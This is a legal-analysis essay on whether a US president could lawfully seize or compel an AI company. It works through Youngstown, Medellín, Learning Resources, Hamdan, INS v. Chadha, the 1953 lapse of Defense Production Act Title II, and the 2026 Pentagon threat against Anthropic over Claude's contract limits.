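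In both cases the executive had no constitutional power of its own to rely on, so it lost once the judges found no statute, and they did not need to decide whether Congress had refused the power. But a president might claim that the Constitution lets him seize an AI company without any statute. A challenger would then want to argue that the 1953 lapse of the requisition title counts against that claim, and the eviction case does not support that argument.

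### *Medellín*: a treaty that left the next step to Congress

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply in a 2005 memorandum, and the Texas courts refused.

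In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the treaties were "non-self-executing", which means that American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and Congress had not done so. The government argued that the treaties still gave Bush implied authority to make the states comply. Roberts answered that when the Senate approves a treaty on the understanding that it will not be domestic law by itself, it implicitly forbids a president to turn it into domestic law on his own. He therefore placed the memorandum in the third category.

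Roberts found this refusal without any defeated bill or hostile speech. On the scale, *Medellín* belongs with the enacted laws that omit a power, although the text at issue was a treaty. It also resembles a reservation, because the Senate had left the next step to Congress as a whole.

The government also argued from *Dames & Moore* that Congress had accepted actions like Bush's, because presidents had long settled disputes with other countries. Roberts replied that the earlier case rested on a long and unbroken practice, while the government itself had called the memorandum unprecedented. A president who seized an AI company would face the same problem, because the more he stressed that AI had created an unprecedented situation, the harder it would be for him to claim that Congress had accepted such seizures in the past.

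### *Learning Resources*: a power missing from the list

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* is about another power that Congress left out of a statute. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, the law that Carter had used against Iran. The tariffs included a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and most Chinese goods at one point faced a total rate of 145%. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency, and the government argued that this includes imposing tariffs. On 20 February 2026, six justices held that it does not.

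The government had conceded that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the only question left was whether Congress had granted that power. The challengers did not have to prove that Congress had refused it. Silence was enough for them to win, as it would have been under Black's 1952 opinion.

Roberts, writing for all six on this point, observed that IEEPA lists many specific powers and that tariffs are not among them. When Congress grants power over tariffs, it names them and sets limits. Justice Elena Kagan calculated that the statute's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction make 99 possible actions, and that none of them, apart from the one in dispute, raises revenue.

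Kagan also relied on Congress's separate tariff laws, which cap the rate, limit the duration, or require an investigation first. One allows a surcharge of at most 15% for 150 days. If IEEPA allowed any tariff for any length of time, a president could escape all of these limits by identifying a foreign threat. This argument comes close to statutory coverage. But Kagan used the tariff laws to interpret IEEPA, and did not need to decide whether they would override a power that the president held under the Constitution. The challengers had made a stronger argument, that the law on trade deficits displaced any tariff power under IEEPA. The majority did not address it, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, called it insubstantial.

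Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for an extraordinary power.

The decision cites *Youngstown*, but Roberts did not sort the tariffs into Jackson's categories and had little reason to after the government's concession. He quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", in a part of his opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Kavanaugh supported the opposite side with a footnote from Jackson's 1952 opinion, which accepted that Congress may delegate power more loosely in foreign affairs than at home.

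The justices disagreed more sharply about *Dames & Moore*. Kavanaugh pointed out that Reagan had won with only the general tenor of the statutes and the acquiescence of Congress behind him, which is weaker support than a statute about regulating imports. Roberts called the 1981 decision "exceedingly narrow" and listed five passages in which Rehnquist had said much the same. Gorsuch gave a better reason for setting it aside. The Court in 1981 believed that the president had some independent power to settle claims with foreign governments, so his powers overlapped with those of Congress, whereas the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone. If later courts accept Gorsuch's reading, *Dames & Moore* will not help a president who seizes an American company unless he can show that he has some independent power over it.

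The passage closest to seizure is a footnote by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in an opinion no other justice joined. In 1941 Congress amended the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older law on wartime controls, so that the government could take title to foreign-owned property and use it. In 1977 Congress copied the amendment's language about regulating imports into IEEPA but left out its language about taking title. This is better evidence than an ordinary omission, because Congress had the words in front of it and did not keep them. But the omitted language concerns foreign-owned property, so it is much weaker evidence about a company owned mostly by Americans.

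### *Hamdan*: a president who ignored the procedure

Salim Ahmed Hamdan had worked as Osama bin Laden's driver. The government held him at Guantánamo Bay and planned to try him before a military commission under an order that President Bush had issued in November 2001. The commission's rules allowed officials to keep Hamdan out of parts of his trial and to withhold evidence from him. Congress had already legislated on military trials in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which recognizes military commissions but requires their procedures to match those of ordinary military courts as far as practicable.

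In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not go ahead because its structure and procedures violated the code. Justice John Paul Stevens left open whether a president could have set up commissions if Congress had passed no law about them. Even if he could, Stevens wrote, he may not disregard limits that Congress has properly placed on his powers. Marshall had reasoned similarly about the *Flying Fish*. Justice Anthony Kennedy called Jackson's scheme the proper framework in a separate opinion that three other justices joined. According to Justia, he stressed that Bush had acted in a field with "a history of congressional participation and regulation". He contrasted this with a president filling a gap left by Congress.

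In *Hamdan*, Congress had clearly enacted a procedure that rivaled the president's. The challengers did not need to show that Congress had voted down commissions like Bush's, because the Uniform Code of Military Justice already governed such commissions. The principle seems to have wide support. Even Kavanaugh cited *Hamdan* in his 2026 dissent when he wrote that the Supreme Court enforces the limits in a narrow foreign affairs statute.

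The code fitted the case very closely, though, because it dealt with military trials and the president wanted to hold one. An opponent of an AI seizure would have to show that the laws on taking private property fit the takeover of a whole company about as closely.

The refusal in *Hamdan* did not last long. Justice Stephen Breyer had written that nothing prevented Bush from asking Congress for the authority he wanted. Bush asked, and within four months Congress passed a law authorizing military commissions.

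### The border wall and the money Congress withheld

In the winter of 2018–19, President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion to build a wall on the Mexican border. Congress would not agree, and the dispute shut down much of the government for 35 days. In February 2019 Congress passed a spending law with $1.375 billion for fencing in one part of Texas. Trump signed it, declared a national emergency the same day, and announced he would take up to about $6.7 billion more from other accounts, most of it from the Pentagon.

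This is a stronger refusal than a failed bill, because Congress considered the request and enacted a smaller sum. Section 8005 of the Pentagon's spending law also let it transfer funds only for unforeseen military requirements, and never for an item that Congress had denied. Without those limits, the refusal would still have left room for argument. Whether the express ban applied depended on whether Congress had denied the request.

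The government argued that Congress had not denied the "item" in question. Congress had refused to give the Department of Homeland Security money for the wall, but nobody had asked it to let the Pentagon pay for barriers under its program against drug smuggling. Judge Haywood Gilliam, a federal trial judge in California, rejected this argument in May 2019 and blocked part of the plan. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed with him in 2020. In an earlier order, its judges had reasoned that denying a general request also denies narrower versions of it. Judge Daniel Collins dissented and accepted the government's narrower reading of "item".

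David Briones, a judge in Texas, relied on another provision. The spending law barred officials from using other appropriations to increase a project's funding beyond what Congress had approved, unless they had a valid power to transfer the money. Briones ruled in October 2019 that the provision covered the wall.

None of these rulings lasted. In July 2019 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let construction go ahead, because the challengers probably had no right to sue under Section 8005. An appeals court reversed Briones in December 2020 because the plaintiffs before him lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own. President Joe Biden then stopped the construction, and in 2021 the Supreme Court set aside the California judgments without deciding whether Congress had denied the money. An AI company would not have this problem establishing a right to sue, since it could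 sue over the loss of its own property, as the steel companies did.

The wall cases also show that a refusal is easier to prove when the president needs money. The Constitution forbids the government to spend without an appropriation, so the president may not spend if Congress is silent. Silence does not always bar the use of other powers. A president who seized an AI company would have to pay its owners eventually, as Douglas stressed in 1952. But the government could hold the company for months before it had to pay, and a ruling on payment alone might come too late to stop the seizure.

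### The objection from *INS v. Chadha*

All of this invites an objection to the whole practice of looking for refusals outside the text of statutes. It goes roughly like this:

1. Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a text in both houses and presenting it to the president, who may sign or veto it.
2. A bill that dies, an amendment that one house defeats, and a power that Congress does not renew have not gone through this process.
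3. So none of them can take away a power that the president would otherwise have.
4. They are also poor evidence of what Congress wants, because bills fail for many reasons.
5. A court should therefore place a president in the third category only if an enacted law puts him there.

The first premise comes from *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay. A statute allowed either house of Congress to reverse such decisions by resolution, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others. The Supreme Court struck down the statute. Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the House had tried to change Chadha's legal rights, which one house cannot do alone.

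Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that such a veto makes no new law and only cancels an executive decision (summarized in Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). Postell (2026) argues that if the Court allows Congress to hand broad discretion to agencies, it should also let Congress overturn what the agencies do with it. Even if White had won, his view would do little for someone who relies on a failed bill, because he was defending a veto that an enacted statute had given to each house, and no statute provides that a failed bill about seizure limits the president.

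The second premise is true, and the third follows from the first two. But the third applies only to a power that the president would "otherwise have". If the Constitution gives him no power to seize companies, a failed bill takes no power from him, and he loses because no statute authorizes the seizure.

The fourth premise has strong support from the justices. In *Solid Waste Agency v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2001), the government tried to draw an inference from a failed bill about wetlands. The Court answered that members may propose a bill for any number of reasons and reject it for just as many others. In a 1987 dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress may fail to act because members approve of the law as it stands, cannot agree on a change, are unaware of the problem, are indifferent to it or are afraid to vote. The 1941 seizure debate adds another possible reason, that members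 believe the president already has the power.

Frankfurter had written in *Helvering v. Hallock* (1940) that judges "walk on quicksand" when they look for a rule of law in Congress's failure to act. His position in 1952 was consistent with this because he used the House vote of 1947 only to interpret an enacted statute, the Taft-Hartley Act. This is the best reply to the objection, because it lets him accept the first four premises and even the conclusion. The justices in *Hamdan* were similarly interpreting an enacted statute, a 2005 law that the government argued had taken away their power to hear the case. They counted it heavily against the government that Congress had rejected wording that would have done exactly that.

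Frankfurter's reply does not help with a bill that simply dies. Nor is every judge willing to look at legislative history. In the 2026 tariff case, Justice Jackson rested her separate opinion on committee reports, and Kagan mentioned them in a footnote as further proof. Gorsuch warned against confusing what legislators intended with what they enacted. A lawyer who relied almost entirely on a debate in the *Congressional Record* would probably do worse before the present justices than the steel companies did before theirs.

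Jackson's third category covers the implied will of Congress as well as the expressed, so an express ban is not the only thing that counts. In *Medellín*, Roberts found an implicit prohibition in treaties that did not contain an express one. But this does not turn a failed bill into an implied prohibition, because Jackson found the implied will in three statutes and Roberts found it in treaties that the Senate had approved. An opponent of an AI seizure who argues from implied will still has to name the enacted text that implies it.

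The objection also works against presidents. If Congress's failure to act cannot take a power away, it is hard to see why it should give one, yet in *Dames & Moore* the Court relied partly on Congress's failure to object. A strict follower of *Chadha* would have to doubt that reasoning too. The president would then lose his best precedent for acting when Congress is silent, and would need either a statute or a clear constitutional power.

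### Bills that Congress passed and the president vetoed

*Chadha* also weakened Congress's check on emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that did not go to the president. In 1985, after *Chadha*, Congress made the resolution subject to his veto. In March 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's border emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The president can declare an emergency alone, but Congress effectively needs two-thirds of each house to end it if he objects.

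In *The Youngstown Canon*, the law professor Eichensehr (2021) proposes a partial remedy, starting with a resolution that both houses pass but the president vetoes. Such a resolution does not fit easily on the scale because it is stronger than a defeated proposal and weaker than an enacted law. She writes in Just Security's *What to Do with Vetoed Bills* that it cannot be binding law, but that treating it as a nullity would be unsatisfying. The Constitution requires only a majority in both houses to make a law when the president agrees.

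Eichensehr argues that judges should read a president's claimed authority narrowly when it is ambiguous and he has vetoed a bill or resolution that both houses passed against his view. The vetoed measure does not become law, and it has no effect if the president's authority is clear. She would apply the rule to war powers and ending treaties as well as to emergencies.

George (2010) had made a narrower proposal, that courts looking for the will of Congress also consider vetoed bills that tried to clarify an existing, vague grant of power to the president. He found that courts usually turn to enacted laws for this, and less often to legislative history.

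A defender of the presidency could object that the veto is part of how the Constitution makes law, and that both proposals give Congress back some of what it lost to the veto. This criticism seems fair but limited, because a judge facing an ambiguous statute has to choose some reading of it, and the votes of two majorities are better evidence than most of what judges use.

The rule would not have helped the steel companies, since Congress passed nothing against Truman. It would probably matter for an AI company only after the president had acted. If both houses voted to end the seizure and he vetoed the resolution, the company could ask a court to read an unclear statute, such as Title I of the Defense Production Act, against him. A bill to end the seizure would not count under either proposal if it never came to a vote.

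## The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president take machines and materials from a company by executive order and pay for them afterwards. It took effect on 8 September 1950, during the Korean War, and ended on 30 June 1953. Anyone who argues that Congress has refused presidents the power to seize an AI company will probably cite the end of Title II, but how much that proves depends on what the title allowed and how it ended.

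### What Title II allowed

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman asked Congress for powers to turn industry toward military production. Congress granted them in the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, which had seven titles. Title I let him prioritize defense orders and allocate materials, Title III helped finance new capacity, and Titles IV to VI dealt with prices, wages, labor disputes and credit. Title II contained only section 201.

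Under section 201 the president could requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, as well as materials and facilities necessary to make, service or operate such equipment. He could take the property or only the use of it. The act's definitions made these terms broader than they look. "Materials" included "technical information, and processes", and "facilities" excluded only farms, places of worship and private homes.

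Congress had been more cautious in an earlier requisition law. *To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property required* (1941) gave President Roosevelt a similar power until 30 June 1943 but exempted machinery that an operating factory or business was using and needed. Section 201 had no such exemption, so Truman could have taken machines off a working production line.

Before he took anything, the president had to determine that:

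1. national defense needed the use of the property;
2. the need was immediate and would not allow for delay or for another source of supply;
3. the government had exhausted all other means of getting the use of the property on fair and reasonable terms.

The 1950 text did not require a hearing or a court order. The president set the price, which had to be just compensation under the Fifth Amendment as of the day of the taking. An owner who thought the price too low got 75% of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. If the president valued a machine at $100,000 and its owner thought it was worth $140,000, the owner would receive $75,000 and could sue for the other $65,000.

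Owners could sometimes buy their property back. If the government no longer needed a piece of real estate, the original owner could buy it at fair value, and three appraisers would settle any disagreement about the price. The president had to offer former owners of movable property a similar chance where practicable, except for interchangeable goods and items worth less than $1,000.

Congress meant the power to be temporary. Under the 1950 act, Title II would end on 30 June 1952, and in its last year the government could use it only for defense contracts it had already signed. The two houses could also vote jointly to end it sooner, without the president's signature.

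### The 1951 amendment and the steel crisis

In July 1951 Congress amended section 201 and added "and condemn" to the title's heading, making it "Authority to requisition and condemn", according to the notes to the codified text of the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950*. The amendment affected land and buildings most. The original section apparently let a president requisition real property by order, since one subsection dealt with selling it back. By 1952 a president could still take a machine by order but would have to start court proceedings to take a plant. Vinson wrote that the act let a president requisition equipment and condemn real estate, and Jackson described the condemnation of facilities as a procedure that could also cover temporary use.

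In the steel seizure case, the government's lawyers called the court route in section 201(b) "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand", words that Justice Black quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. They must have meant the amended subsection, because the original 201(b) only set out how owners could get real property back.

The complaint was believable in practice, since Truman wanted most of the country's steel mills within hours. But it was a poor legal argument, because by calling the procedure slow, the government conceded that Congress had provided one. Jackson counted that procedure among the three policies that kept the seizure out of his second category.

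### How the title ended

Congress kept Title II after the steel decision, renewing for another year the president's power to requisition equipment and condemn plants. The Court ruled on 2 June 1952 that Truman could not seize the steel mills, and four weeks later he signed the U.S. Congress' *To amend and extend the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1952). Truman (1952) explained in *Statement by the President on the Defense Production Act Amendments* that his production powers would otherwise have expired at midnight, and that the new law made few changes to the provisions on production and allocation.

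The next renewal left out the requisition power. Republicans now controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, and President Dwight Eisenhower approved the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953) on 30 June, the day the old powers expired. Section 11 extended most of Titles I, III and VII for two years and provided that Title II and "all authority conferred thereunder" would end that night. The armistice in Korea followed on 27 July.

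Title II ended while Congress was shrinking the whole wartime program. The 1953 law also cut back some of the powers it kept. Presidents could now use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if they found that the material was scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that there was no less disruptive way to meet the need. Congress narrowed the definition of national defense to military and atomic production, military aid to other countries, stockpiling and directly related work. It also replaced its 1950 declaration that civilian production "must be curtailed" with a milder one that mobilization still required "some diversion" of materials and facilities.

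Section 11 gives no reason for ending the requisition power. Two reports from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for members of Congress, describe the event differently. Else (2009), in *Defense Production Act*, writes that Congress "terminated" the title "in the wake of the 1952 steel strike", which suggests a response to Truman's seizure or to the strike that followed it. In *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014), Congress "allowed" Titles II, IV, V and VI "to lapse". Neither report describes any argument over requisition. Showing that members of Congress fought over this power in 1953, as they had fought over seizure in 1947, would require a committee report or a speech like Taft's. Judging by the statutes alone, Congress let the power expire on schedule and renewed the parts of the act that it still wanted.

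Congress has renewed the act repeatedly since then, 52 times by 2014 according to the Congressional Research Service, without reviving Title II. It formally repealed Title II, along with Titles IV, V and VI, as part of one of these renewals on 30 September 2009.

The repeal changed very little, because section 201 had been without effect for 56 years and the official code already omitted it. Before 2009, Congress could perhaps have revived the title by changing its end date. Now it would have to enact the text again. A rewrite of the act proposed in 2026 would reuse the number Title II for financial incentives. Else wrote in May 2009 that four of the seven titles "have been repealed", more than four months before the repeal. That wording suggests a deliberate decision, which an expiry date does not.

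### The case for a refusal

The best argument that the lapse was a refusal relies on section 11 of the 1953 law, in which Congress listed the titles it would keep and those it would end, and put requisition among the latter. Both houses passed that section and the president signed it, so it answers the objection from *Chadha* better than a failed bill does. An opponent of an AI seizure could add that Congress revisited the act dozens of times afterwards and never restored the power.

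Jackson's opinion in the steel case also helps this argument. He praised granting emergency powers by statute, which he called "special, temporary law, perhaps, but law nonetheless". If this is how emergency powers should work, the end date is a condition of the grant, just like the requirement to try fair terms first, and a president who requisitions property after that date has ignored a limit that Congress set. Marshall reasoned in *Little v. Barreme* that a power to seize ships sailing to France ruled out seizing ships coming from it. By the same reasoning, a power to requisition until June 1953 might rule out requisitions after that date.

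But the law that limited the navy was in force when a navy captain took the *Flying Fish*, whereas Title II and its conditions have lapsed. Section 11 ended the authority that Title II had "conferred", and a president who claimed a constitutional power to seize a company would not be using that authority. Truman did not rely on it either. A court would need some sign that Congress meant to forbid seizures before it could treat the end of a grant as a ban.

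Section 11 also reflects a less deliberate choice than it first seems to. Much of it is a list of dates. The sentence that ended Title II also ended section 104, a limit on imports of fats and oils, and nobody would infer from this that Congress had permanently rejected such limits. The next sentence provided that Titles IV and V "shall terminate" on 30 April 1953, but they had already expired by the time Eisenhower signed the law two months later.

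The later renewals add little evidence that Congress rejected requisition. The count of 52 includes many short stopgap extensions, which Congress typically passes to keep a law alive while it works on a longer one. A renewal is evidence against requisition only if somebody proposed to restore the power and lost. Otherwise the renewal belongs near the bottom of the scale, with the powers that nobody proposed to grant or forbid. The repeal of 2009 is slightly better evidence, because Congress at least addressed Title II by number. But the repeal removed four expired titles in one provision, so it is weak evidence of a considered view about requisition.

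The strongest evidence against the refusal argument is how Congress treated wage and price controls. Presidents had imposed these under Title IV, which lapsed in the same spring as Title II. In 1992 Congress added a new section 104, which provides that nobody may read the act as allowing wage or price controls unless Congress first authorizes them by joint resolution. Congress therefore knew how to expressly reserve a lapsed power to itself, but it did not do so for requisition. An opponent of seizure could answer that officials might read Title I as allowing price controls but were unlikely to read it as allowing requisition, so Congress had no need to guard against that. That may be true, but it would mean that Congress left requisition out because the subject never came up.

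Else's phrase about the steel strike is not enough to support the argument. It fits the order of events, but he cites no statement that links the end of Title II to the seizure. The renewal of June 1952 also counts against such a link, because if Congress had wanted to punish presidents for what Truman did, it could have done so that month. The Congress of 1953 had a different majority and may have thought differently, though the text of its law does not show this.

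### The case for ordinary expiry

The simplest explanation is that Title II expired because the war it was written for was ending. Like most earlier grants of seizure power, it originally had an end date. Congress extended that date while the fighting lasted and stopped when the armistice was close. In 1952, the justices had focused on the debate and statute that followed the lapse of the wartime seizure power, rather than on the lapse itself. No comparable debate or statute followed the 1953 lapse.

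The lapse of the whole act in 1990 supports this account. The Defense Production Act expired on 20 October 1990, while American forces were gathering in Saudi Arabia for a possible war with Iraq. Congress did not renew it until August 1991, months after the war ended, and then backdated the renewal to the day of the lapse. Because Congress later acted as if the gap had never existed, the lapse can only sensibly be read as a delay, rather than a refusal to let the president issue priority orders.

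On 8 January 1991, President George H. W. Bush issued an order to speed up deliveries to the military. As Else notes, he based it on other statutes that were still in force, rather than treating the gap as permission to act alone. A president who relied on existing statutes in this way would be much safer in court than one who argued that an expired statute had left him free to use his own powers.

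There are two good objections to this account. First, Congress closed the 1990 gap within ten months but has not revived Title II in more than seventy years, through the rest of the Cold War and several other wars. Second, the end of the Korean War does not explain why Congress kept Titles I and III. Congress evidently thought that priority orders and production subsidies were worth having during a long standoff with the Soviet Union, and that requisition was not. This was a judgment of a kind, and it fits Frankfurter's view that Congress regarded seizure as a drastic power.

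Still, judging that presidents did not need requisition power after 1953 is different from deciding that they must never take property in an unforeseen emergency. Long congressional inaction is what Jackson called "inertia, indifference or quiescence", and he put it in his second category. Ordinary expiry explains the record better than refusal does. It accounts for the 1952 renewal, the list of dates in section 11 and the absence of any ban like the one on price controls, all of which count against the refusal argument.

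### The case that the lapse helps the president

A government lawyer might even argue that the lapse strengthens the president's position, because statutes now cover seizures less fully than they did when Jackson wrote. Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category because Congress had already passed statutes on seizing property, and Title II supplied one of the three policies he cited. With that title gone, a president who takes a data center no longer bypasses the procedure that the government called cumbersome in 1952.

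From 1950 to 1953, the president could take a company's machines only for defense and only after trying to get them on fair terms. If the argument is right, he may now be able to take them without meeting either condition. It sounds perverse that Congress would have enlarged the president's powers by taking one of them away, but this result comes from the framework itself. Marshall and Clark both thought that a president might have more power where Congress had passed no law than where it had passed a limited one, so he may regain some power when a limited law ends.

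The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that it only removes an obstacle to seizure. The president would still need a constitutional power to take property, and Jackson doubted that commanding the armed forces gave him one. Under Black's opinion the president would be worse off, because he has lost a statute he could have used.

Second, Title II was never the only relevant law. Jackson also relied on the draft law and the Taft-Hartley Act, and Douglas noted that the federal government's power to condemn property was already well established. The lapse of Title II does not settle how much the other statutes still cover, so a judge would have to look at every statute on taking private property that is now in force. The lapse probably weakens Jackson's reasoning somewhat today, but not enough for a lawyer to count on it to put the president in the second category.

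An opponent of an AI seizure also has to be careful in combining these arguments, because showing statutory coverage as Jackson did would be easier if Title II were still in force, while the refusal argument depends on its having lapsed. The lapse helps the opponent most by supporting premise 2, that no statute in force authorizes the seizure. If Title II had not lapsed, much of an AI takeover would fall in Jackson's first category, where presidents usually win.

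### What Title II would have reached at an AI company

Suppose Title II were still in force and a president wanted to use an AI company's best model for military planning. He would need the company's chips, the data center that houses them, the model weights and people who know how to run it all.

The chips would be the easiest to get. They are equipment, so the president could requisition them by order, or requisition only their use for a year or so. The 1941 law would have let the company object that it was using the chips and needed them for its business, but section 201 allowed no such defense. If a cloud provider like Amazon owned the chips, the president would send the order to the provider instead.

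The president would still have to make the required findings, including that no other source of supply was available. That would be hard to claim if a competitor was willing to sell the government the use of a comparable model. He would also have to show that he had first tried to reach fair terms with the company. Today he has no Title II power to requisition the chips, even if he could support those findings.

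The data center would probably have counted as a facility, since the statute's definition of that word excluded nothing similar. Under the 1950 text, the president could probably have requisitioned it by order as a facility necessary to operate the chips. After the 1951 amendment, he would have had to condemn it through a court, though he could have asked for temporary use only. The government found this route too slow for steel mills, and it might well seem even slower to a president who thought a rival country was about to overtake American AI. Now that Title II has lapsed, he would need another statute to condemn the building.

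The weights are the hardest case. Nobody in 1950 had anything like them in mind, but Congress included technical information in its definition of "materials". Section 201 reached materials only if they were necessary to make, service or operate equipment. The government would argue that a computer bought to run a particular model needs that model's weights to operate. The company would answer that the chips work without any particular weights, and that the weights are its main product, not a means of operating something else. The government could avoid this dispute by calling the weights "supplies" instead. The government seems to have the better argument, because the act expressly covered information as well as physical goods.

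The rules on payment and return would also be hard to apply to weights. The government could requisition the use of the weights by copying them, and the company would keep the original and stay in business. A court would have to decide what the copy was worth, which might depend mostly on whether the government could keep it secret. If the president later sold the copy back, the company could never be sure that no other copy remained.

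The president could not requisition the staff, because Section 201 covered only property and its use. Congress also excluded employment contracts from the orders the president could prioritize under Title I. In 1952 Sawyer had called on the heads of the steel companies to serve as operating managers for the government, but nothing in Title II provided for this. A president who had requisitioned the chips and the weights would still have had to persuade the researchers to work for him, or hire others.

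Section 201 also required the president to find that the *use* of the property was needed for national defense. A president could make that finding if he wanted the weights in order to run the model, but he would have much more difficulty if he thought the model too dangerous for anybody to run, because he would then be taking the weights to prevent their use.

These limits also matter to the refusal argument. Even at its broadest, Title II was a power to take things that a company owned. It did not clearly let a president take over the company itself, with its contracts, customers and managers, as Truman did with the steel companies. If a court treated the 1953 lapse as a refusal, it would have to decide whether Congress had refused only the power to requisition equipment and facilities, or also the larger power to run a business.

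## The compulsory powers Congress left in force

With the requisition title gone, a president who wanted to take over an AI company would look for another statute before claiming any power of his own. If he found one, the seizure would fall into Jackson's first category, and what Congress had refused would not matter. Two laws come closest to authorizing a takeover. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government give a company orders but leaves the company with its owners. A clause from the 1948 draft law lets the government take possession of a plant, but only after the owner has refused or failed to fill an order.

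### What Title I allows

Agencies mostly use Title I for priority orders. If the president considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", he can make a company perform a government contract before any other. Rozenshtein compares this to jumping a queue. With a priority order for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the Pentagon would get the same product as every other customer, but sooner. Agencies regularly buy military goods and software this way.

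Title I also lets the president make any company he finds capable accept a contract it does not want. He can also *allocate* materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them, how much and on what conditions. The government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories this way during the Korean War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two administrations used these powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

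Presidents have otherwise barely used allocation since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Baker thinks the broad wording is the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". If he is right, the government would have trouble persuading a court that Congress meant those words to authorize something as large as taking over a company.

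To issue a priority order, the president only has to consider it necessary or appropriate. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also make the two findings about scarcity that Congress added in 1953.

The statute requires these two findings only for controls on the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report on a pending bill, treats them as a condition on all of Title I. A president could therefore order Anthropic to serve the Pentagon first without either finding, but he would need both before rationing AI chips among civilian buyers.

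The president would rarely have trouble connecting an order to national defense. Congress has widened the definition of the term since 1953, and it now includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

### Why an order is different from possession

A company that receives a Title I order is still run by its own managers, who decide how to fill the order, whom to employ and what to do with any capacity left over. The government pays for what it gets, and the act protects the company from damages if filling the order delays its deliveries to other customers. In 1952, by contrast, Sawyer could set wages at the steel mills and overrule the companies' presidents.

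Title I makes willful disobedience a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply, but neither remedy puts a cabinet secretary in charge of the business.

The government's best answer relies on the word "facilities". If the president may allocate facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, he could try to allocate all of a company's data centers to the government for a year, on the condition that a federal official decides what runs on them. The company would keep its name, shareholders and staff but lose control of nearly everything it needs to operate.

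The rest of the 1950 act makes this reading hard to accept. Congress let the president allocate facilities under Title I and requisition them under the old Title II, on much stricter conditions. If allocation had already included taking over a plant, no president would have had a reason to use Title II. Kagan made much the same argument in the tariff case. Truman's lawyers also never claimed that Title I authorized the steel seizure, though the title was in force and steel was an obvious material to allocate. So Title II is better evidence of what "allocate" meant in 1950 than of any refusal by Congress in 1953.

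A judge could still uphold a limited allocation, such as a tenth of a company's computing power for six months. An allocation of everything the company has, with officials giving the instructions, would amount to a seizure. A court would probably want clearer authorization from Congress before allowing that, especially if it applied the major questions doctrine.

### The threat against Anthropic

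The government came close to testing Title I on an AI company in early 2026. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Defense Production Act if Amodei did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

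Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing that the act is unrelated to AI. Biden had already used its information-gathering powers on AI companies, and the Georgetown research center CSET, in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, had judged that the act could apply substantially to AI. But an information request is much milder than a compulsory contract. Rozenshtein thought the lawfulness of Hegseth's threat would depend on what exactly Hegseth demanded, and he considered two possibilities.

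The more likely demand was for Claude without the limits in the contract. The government would argue that this is the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, and that it only wants different terms of sale. It could then rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a product it doesn't sell to anyone.

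The company has some protection under the Commerce Department's regulations on priority orders, which normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who is unwilling to meet its regular terms of sale. But the government could remove both protections, because they apply only unless the department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, thought that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed that the question was open, but thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favored the government.

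Hegseth could instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions built into the model. This looks much more like an order for a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have long held that the Defense Production Act can make a company accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly, and it did not. The act's text gives the government some support, because its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. The government would also have a better case than the FBI had against Apple, because Congress wrote the act to compel companies.

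Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment problem. If a company makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove the model's restrictions might force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some of the ways platforms select and arrange content are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle goes. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether the principle covers AI training.

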